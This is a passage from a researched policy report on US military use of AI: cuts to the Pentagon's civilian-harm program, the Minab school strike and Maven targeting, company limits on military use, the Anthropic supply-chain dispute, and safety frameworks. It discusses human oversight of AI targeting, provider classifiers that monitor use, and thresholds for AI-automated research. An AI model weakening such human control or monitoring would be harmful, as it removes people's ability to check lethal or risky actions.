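Hegseth regarded civilian-protection work as a distraction from "maximum lethality". In early 2025 he asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, and ending the program. According to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One, nine commanders chose the first option, the smallest cut. The commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the full program. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target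 misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership wanted to end the program.

Hegseth cut the staff by far more than 65%. Published counts differ, partly because they come from different dates and perhaps because they define the staff differently. The Intercept (2026) took its figures from a report on the center. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* used research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group that employs the article's author.

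| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dedicated staff | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| All dedicated staff | More than 160 | About 10% of the original number | Just Security |
| The center | 40 | Nine, at the end of 2025 | The Intercept |
| The center | Nearly 40 | Seven, by mid-2026 | Just Security |
| Central Command | 16 | One | Defense One |

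Central Command had said its team needed at least nine people to function. Funding also fell. The program had cost around $80 million a year across all commands. The administration tried to cut the funding for fiscal year 2026, but Congress provided $11.6 million, labeled "conflict operations analysis". It is unclear whether the Pentagon spent that money on protecting civilians, and its 2027 budget request appears to contain nothing for the program.

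### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon's inspector general began examining the plan before Trump returned to office. It reported in May 2026 that the department had at least partly completed all 11 objectives by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the September deadline (DoD Inspector General, 2026).

Some of the program's problems predated Hegseth. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. A database for recording civilian harm was due in October 2025, but it was still unusable in user testing.

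The larger cause was a set of proposals in February 2025, when the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately suggested that Hegseth close or shrink the center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center.

Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the program fell apart anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped funding the database, and one command had given up most of its staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another command said they did not want to spend resources on a program that might soon change. People who expected the rule to be withdrawn stopped following it while it was still in force.

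The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction and asked for a plan to meet both statutes. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, refused to write one. He argued that the department had obeyed the first statute because it had named a senior official, and the second because the center still had full-time staff.

The inspector general rejected both arguments, with good reason. The first statute requires the official to develop a policy and oversee compliance with it, and the second gives the center nine purposes. The missing database alone was meant to serve three of them. But an inspector general can only make recommendations, and the report lists the matter as unresolved. Just Security says the report found that the Pentagon is violating the law, but the inspector general's own wording is weaker. Army Times (2026) reported that Representative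 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leaders at a hearing that week, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

By then Colby had changed course. In April 2026 he proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original number, and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. Most commanders had chosen roughly this option a year earlier. One defense official told ProPublica that the program would be "dead" without those commanders. The statute also helped by keeping a center in existence for Colby to rebuild.

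The revival was still under consideration in late August, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), and no final decision appears to be public as of early December. In September, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped found met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

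### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards base in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 deaths, most of them children. Other counts exceed 170.

The United States has not formally accepted blame, though it has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. A preliminary military assessment in March found the United States at fault, a US official told NPR (via Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon opened a formal investigation, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers were holding back the nearly finished document until at least November 3.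 It does not appear to have come out since.

The military also used AI heavily in the campaign. Senior officials said it relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Just Security, the first day's pace of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what US forces could process before Maven.

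The claim that AI caused the Minab strike is much weaker. According to accounts of the preliminary inquiry, the cause was outdated information in a Defense Intelligence Agency record, which still classed the school as a military site. Investigators were reportedly examining whether an AI-assisted mapping system had contributed, but officials called that unlikely, according to Just Security. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were at fault for feeding old data into Maven. Air Force Times repeated their account. These former officials were not speaking for the investigation, and some may have had an interest in defending the software.

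The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes a July CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to the sources, the targeting platform displayed these alerts. If they are right, AI could still have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than anyone could recheck them, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

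It is also unproven whether the cuts to the civilian harm program contributed. Eleven senators raised the question in a letter to Hegseth in April. Central Command had predicted this kind of error, and the team lost in the cuts had worked on mapping schools. Even the full team of 16 would have had more than 60 targets each on the first day, so it could have helped only by checking the target list beforehand. The public evidence does not show whether it would have had the chance to do so.

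The cuts more clearly weakened the response. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, whether it had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran, and he said it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only Minab matched a US strike. A weekend is very little time to investigate nearly 40 incidents, and Just Security notes that the conclusion conflicts with civil society reporting.

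At hearings on the wider use of AI, officials mostly defended its speed. Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon before a House committee, described Maven as a way to "amplify human judgment" and said its users had quadrupled. Republican Representative Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes (NOTUS, *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*). Witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval might not amount to control when targets arrive faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

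The Minab strike supports the witnesses' view, since people apparently did approve it. A House bill from July, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would require more than approval. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. That could catch an invented or misread target, but it might not have saved the school, because the faulty record was reportedly made by people. A limit on the age of target information would fit the known facts better, and it would apply to targeting software that DoD Directive 3000.09 does not readily cover.

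### A ban compared with an office

The Section 1045 ban and the law on the civilian protection center are both binding, and Congress has repealed neither. The ban has held in practice so far, but the center has lost about four-fifths of its staff.

A secretary of defense can comply with the ban by doing nothing, but the center needs staff, money and a building every year, so it declines if the secretary does not act. Hegseth could leave jobs unfilled and proposals undecided without openly defying the law.

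A breach of the ban is also easier to identify than a breach of the law requiring the center. One waterboarding session would violate the ban, and every interrogator can look up whether a method is allowed. Cutting the center's staff from 40 to 39 is clearly lawful and cutting it to zero clearly isn't, but Congress set no minimum in between, so Colby could argue that seven was enough. Outsiders would also struggle to challenge the cuts in court, because few people could show that the cuts had injured them.

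Congress could make the duty more precise by setting a minimum number of staff for the center and each command, reserving money that the Pentagon may not spend on anything else, and requiring a senior officer to certify before a campaign that the teams are in place. Officials tend to treat a fixed minimum as a target, and they can fill posts with people who have no influence over strikes. Even so, a minimum would have forced Hegseth to ask Congress before reducing Central Command's team to one person.

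A precise ban covers only what its drafters anticipated. The interrogation manual's list of permitted methods works because interrogators need only a few, and Congress could accept losing the rest. Nobody could write a similar list of every lawful airstrike. Protecting civilians depends on people who notice, for example, that a building has become a school. A statute can require the military to employ such people more easily than it can make commanders listen to them.

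## Company limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Pentagon buys its most capable AI models from a handful of companies, which can restrain it by refusing to sell or by setting conditions on sales. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all prohibited some military uses of their technology. Google and OpenAI dropped their bans before any official ordered them to. Anthropic kept two narrower limits in 2026 after the defense secretary demanded that it remove them, and the government then tried to bar it from federal work.

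### Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied image-recognition software for it. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 a senior manager told staff that Google would not renew the contract.

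Six days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. He still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles.

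After Google withdrew from Maven, other contractors took over the work, and Palantir became the most important of them. The military later used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran.

Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't name any use it will refuse.

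The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Pichai was chief executive both when Google made it and when Google removed it, and the company's leaders gave competition as the reason for removing it. One of them, Hassabis, had reportedly sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that its technology stay out of military use. The staff who had won the pledge had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees who had protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

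Google returned to military work over several years. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and an AI agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy for customers banned use for "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy without that phrase. It did not announce the removal, but a reporter noticed within days. Customers still could not use its models to develop weapons or hurt people, but other military work was no longer banned. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency. In June 2025 it won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

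### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" term

Anthropic wrote its limits into the terms on which it sold its model, Claude, to the military. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Lin wrote that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

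Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the written limits.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

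| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term |
| February 26 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
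| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| March 9 | Anthropic challenges the government in two courts |
| March 26 | Lin blocks the measures before her with a preliminary injunction |
| April 8 | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend a second designation |
| June 5 | Trump signs NSPM-11 |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
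| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security and let the Pentagon exclude the company from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

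Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. But negotiations continued, and on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here."

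### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On the day Trump banned Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own to the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes".

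The two could coexist because the contract mostly ties its limits to existing rules. Its weapons clause bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 lets an approved weapon select and strike targets by itself, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions.

OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was written, so later policy changes would not loosen it. If that reading is right, the contract turns part of Directive 3000.09 into a binding rule for OpenAI's models, and the 2023 text would keep applying to them after Hegseth rewrites the directive. However, OpenAI would have to be willing to enforce the clause against a very large customer.

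OpenAI relied more heavily on technical controls. It provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones. It also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that flag forbidden uses, and promised to keep its own staff involved. OpenAI argued that these controls protect better than a usage policy. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was following its terms. But a model that runs only in the cloud can still be used in targeting. By September, according to Michael, people working with Maven were using newer versions of ChatGPT.

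In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI was more generous in public and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

After widespread criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published additions to the contract on March 2. The new language rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans but still leaves room for the military to collect information about them by accident. Altman also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services (The Intercept, 2026). A day later, the two sides had reportedly not signed the revision (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

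The Pentagon was willing to add surveillance limits for OpenAI the same week it cut off Anthropic in a dispute partly about surveillance. It probably objected less to what Anthropic's limits covered than to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to the second. The two courts reached opposite results. The fullest public account of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, other than the opinion itself, is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, an AI news site.

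| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Motive | The supplier must be hostile | Irrelevant |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
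| Chance to respond | The government had to offer one first | Offering one afterwards was enough |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's ban | The designation stands |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that under the 2018 law, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it appears beside words like "sabotage", and that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

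The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Michael first warned that Anthropic could alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Katsas replied that the Pentagon needs those new versions, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains one. Anthropic does shape Claude's behavior through training, as does every company that trains a model.

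There was evidence for both courts' views on free speech. Hegseth made his threat on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But in his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had also kept the same limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret clearance and nothing but praise. Lin's explanation fits the memo better and also accounts for Michael's email, which makes little sense if he believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

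Even Lin's ruling does not bind the military to Anthropic's limits. She protected the company from retaliation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier or lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The Pentagon would not breach her order by using another company's model for mass surveillance of Americans.

Both cases were unsettled in early December 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August decision. The government's earlier appeal, against the March injunction, had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition to that court that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20, the full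 court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stays in force until the full court acts.

### How NSPM-11 treats a supplier's limits

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, extended the dispute from one company to all of them. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the agencies depend on. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

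Section 3(b) penalizes companies that repeatedly act against these policies by ordering an end to their contracts, even if they work only as subcontractors. If a supplier insists on a limit in successive negotiations, an official could call that a pattern of trying to prevent use and end all the supplier's contracts.

The government can normally terminate a contract for default only if the supplier has breached it, and the supplier may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. A company that enforces terms the government signed has not breached the contract, so the government is more likely to terminate for convenience.

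Breaking Defense read the memorandum as an order to drop any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the wording is narrower, since it concerns the "capability" to prevent use and never mentions usage policies. Read literally, it threatens OpenAI's arrangement more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI runs safety software that it can update, whereas Anthropic had only a written promise from its customer. The government can approve OpenAI's safeguards, but it could later withdraw that approval.

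Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, this provision lets the NSA keep using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model. An agency that badly needs a product can therefore keep buying it from a supplier that other agencies must drop.

If a later president withdrew NSPM-11, the contracts that agencies had signed under it would keep their "any lawful use" clauses until they expired or the parties changed them.

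### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case starts with democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, whereas Amodei is unelected. A supplier that could stop a lawful operation would hold a power that the Constitution gives to others. The D.C. Circuit majority took this view, writing that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

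Michael testified that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A crew under missile attack could not wait for that call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic described this as a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection.

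A supplier's limits can also serve causes that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. For example, another company could refuse to let the military use its software to defend a particular ally.

Anthropic's main reply is that "lawful" is too weak a standard because the law has not caught up with AI. On surveillance, Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered. Suppose an agency lawfully buys a week of location records for a million phones, and an analyst needs an hour to work out where one owner lives, works and worships. Doing this for every phone would take a million hours, or about 500 analysts working for a year. The labor required has protected most people's privacy without any statute. If software can do the work in a day, that protection disappears even though the law is the same.

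Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons use on grounds of reliability, telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. This is closer to a manufacturer's warning than to a refusal on moral grounds, and it could stop applying as models improve. The law does not require the Pentagon to heed such a warning, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own Directive 3000.09.

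An "any lawful use" clause also lets the government's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful, as they did with interrogation in 2002. A specific contractual limit gives them less discretion.

The government is right about limits that require a supplier's approval during an operation, but its argument is much weaker against a limit that both sides agreed to in advance. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's terms when it bought Claude, and it could have bought another model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic did not direct any operation by declining to sell Claude for two purposes.

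Anthropic's argument about gaps in the law is an argument for legislation. A company's limit applies only to its own product and lasts only as long as its leaders want it to, while Congress could pass a law that covers every supplier.

### Why Anthropic's limits held, and what they cost

Contract text helped Anthropic because the Pentagon needed the company's signature to remove the limits, whereas Google's and OpenAI's leaders could delete their bans alone. But a contract only allows a company to refuse, and Anthropic's leaders still had to choose to do so. They told the court that selling Claude without the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A future chief executive could decide otherwise and quickly sign the Pentagon's clause.

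The effect of staff pressure is harder to assess. It led Google to make its pledge in 2018 but did not stop the company from dropping it in 2025. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a company with billions in revenue can afford to lose but a start-up that sold only to the military could not. The government's response threatened larger losses. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's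 model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

If firms keep a norm only while doing so costs less than breaking it, a loss on that scale should have made Anthropic give in, unless it expected to lose even more by yielding. But Lin's injunction limited the loss, coming 27 days after Trump's announcement and protecting most of Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. If she had waited until August, Anthropic would have faced six months of lost customers, and its leaders might have reconsidered. The D.C. Circuit offered no such relief. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

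Anthropic's limits therefore remain in writing, but they now apply to very little of what the Pentagon does. Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September 10 and expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, it can much more quickly replace the next one that refuses.

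Company refusals would limit the military itself only if all the capable suppliers refused. If four suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all four would refuse is about 41%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because each can see what happened to the last company that refused. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

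## Safety frameworks and safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework without any outsider's agreement, whereas the Pentagon needed Anthropic's signature to remove the two limits in their contract. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times. OpenAI's written promises go back to 2018, and it has since lost or dismissed many of the people who pressed it to keep them.

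### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stronger filters and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

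The policy changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold for them. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters.

By then Anthropic had loosened the text. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. On May 14, 2025, it decided that third-level security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was applying that level. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from many users getting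 past a model's filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic also fitted the standard to what it could achieve.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the promise to pause. Hegseth's ultimatum over military use came the same day, though Anthropic did not connect the two in its stated reasons. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

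Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own promises on AI that can automate AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that a developer show that even a powerful state could not steal such a model and cause a catastrophe with it. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, log its development work, assess its models' behavior and publish reports. These are mostly promises of effort rather than of the result it recommends for the industry.

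Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that newer models arrived before they ended. Second, the federal government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety. Third, a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard "currently not possible" and said that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

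Competitors' conduct also influenced the decision. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this had not happened yet. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep.

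Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Strictly speaking, it had not, because the policy had always allowed amendments and Anthropic followed the procedure. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a body of trustees. But a promise is little use to other people if its maker can cancel it just before it becomes hard to keep. A board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind.

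Anthropic replaced the pause with two narrower commitments to delay. It will hold back a model capable of automating its research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong protections, it will also hold back such a model until its safety matches theirs. One competitor is enough to release Anthropic from either commitment, by being close to having such a model or by having one without strong protections. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests the first commitment might seldom apply.

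### Faster research and a six-week delay

The threshold for automated research matters because AI that speeds up AI development could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to that progress. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the increase.

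Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less than double, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

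In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold is met only if the overall rate of progress rises. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to the old speed, they would have doubled progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which a steady rate does not show.

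The next month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the company's view of the dangers from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, then examined an unredacted version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But it found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration of AI R&D, and thought it plausible that the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving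 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it filed another amendment stating that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this amendment with a document dated November 9, in which Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner notes that both can be true, because the document concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's expected progress. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid in the filing, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

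Under the policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic would have had to secure a model capable of dramatic acceleration against theft by state-level attackers, and it promised to pause if it could not. The current policy instead requires a full outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report covering such a model. The two conditional delays could also apply, but only if Anthropic's competitors were far behind or all well protected.

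Anthropic slowed down, although nothing in the policy clearly required it to. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release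 of new advanced models.

In February Anthropic deleted its promise to pause, but it still paused in November, so in this one case the practice lasted longer than the written commitment. The earlier promise would have kept training on hold until specified safeguards were ready, whereas Anthropic's managers alone decide when the current delay ends. The delay may also have hurt the company less than it had feared in February. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though investors may also have been reacting to other news, including rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

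Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a company trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days a year. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so the company would nearly always rely on an older model. A company with competitors is unlikely to adopt the longer wait alone.

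### OpenAI's charter, computing pledge and rival clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises more than a pause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that companies racing to build AGI would leave too little time for safety.

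OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the promise. It decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to building AGI, so it can keep competing without admitting a breach. Keeping the promise would also have required OpenAI to give up little in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no commercial product. Now it would mean giving up a large business to help a competitor.

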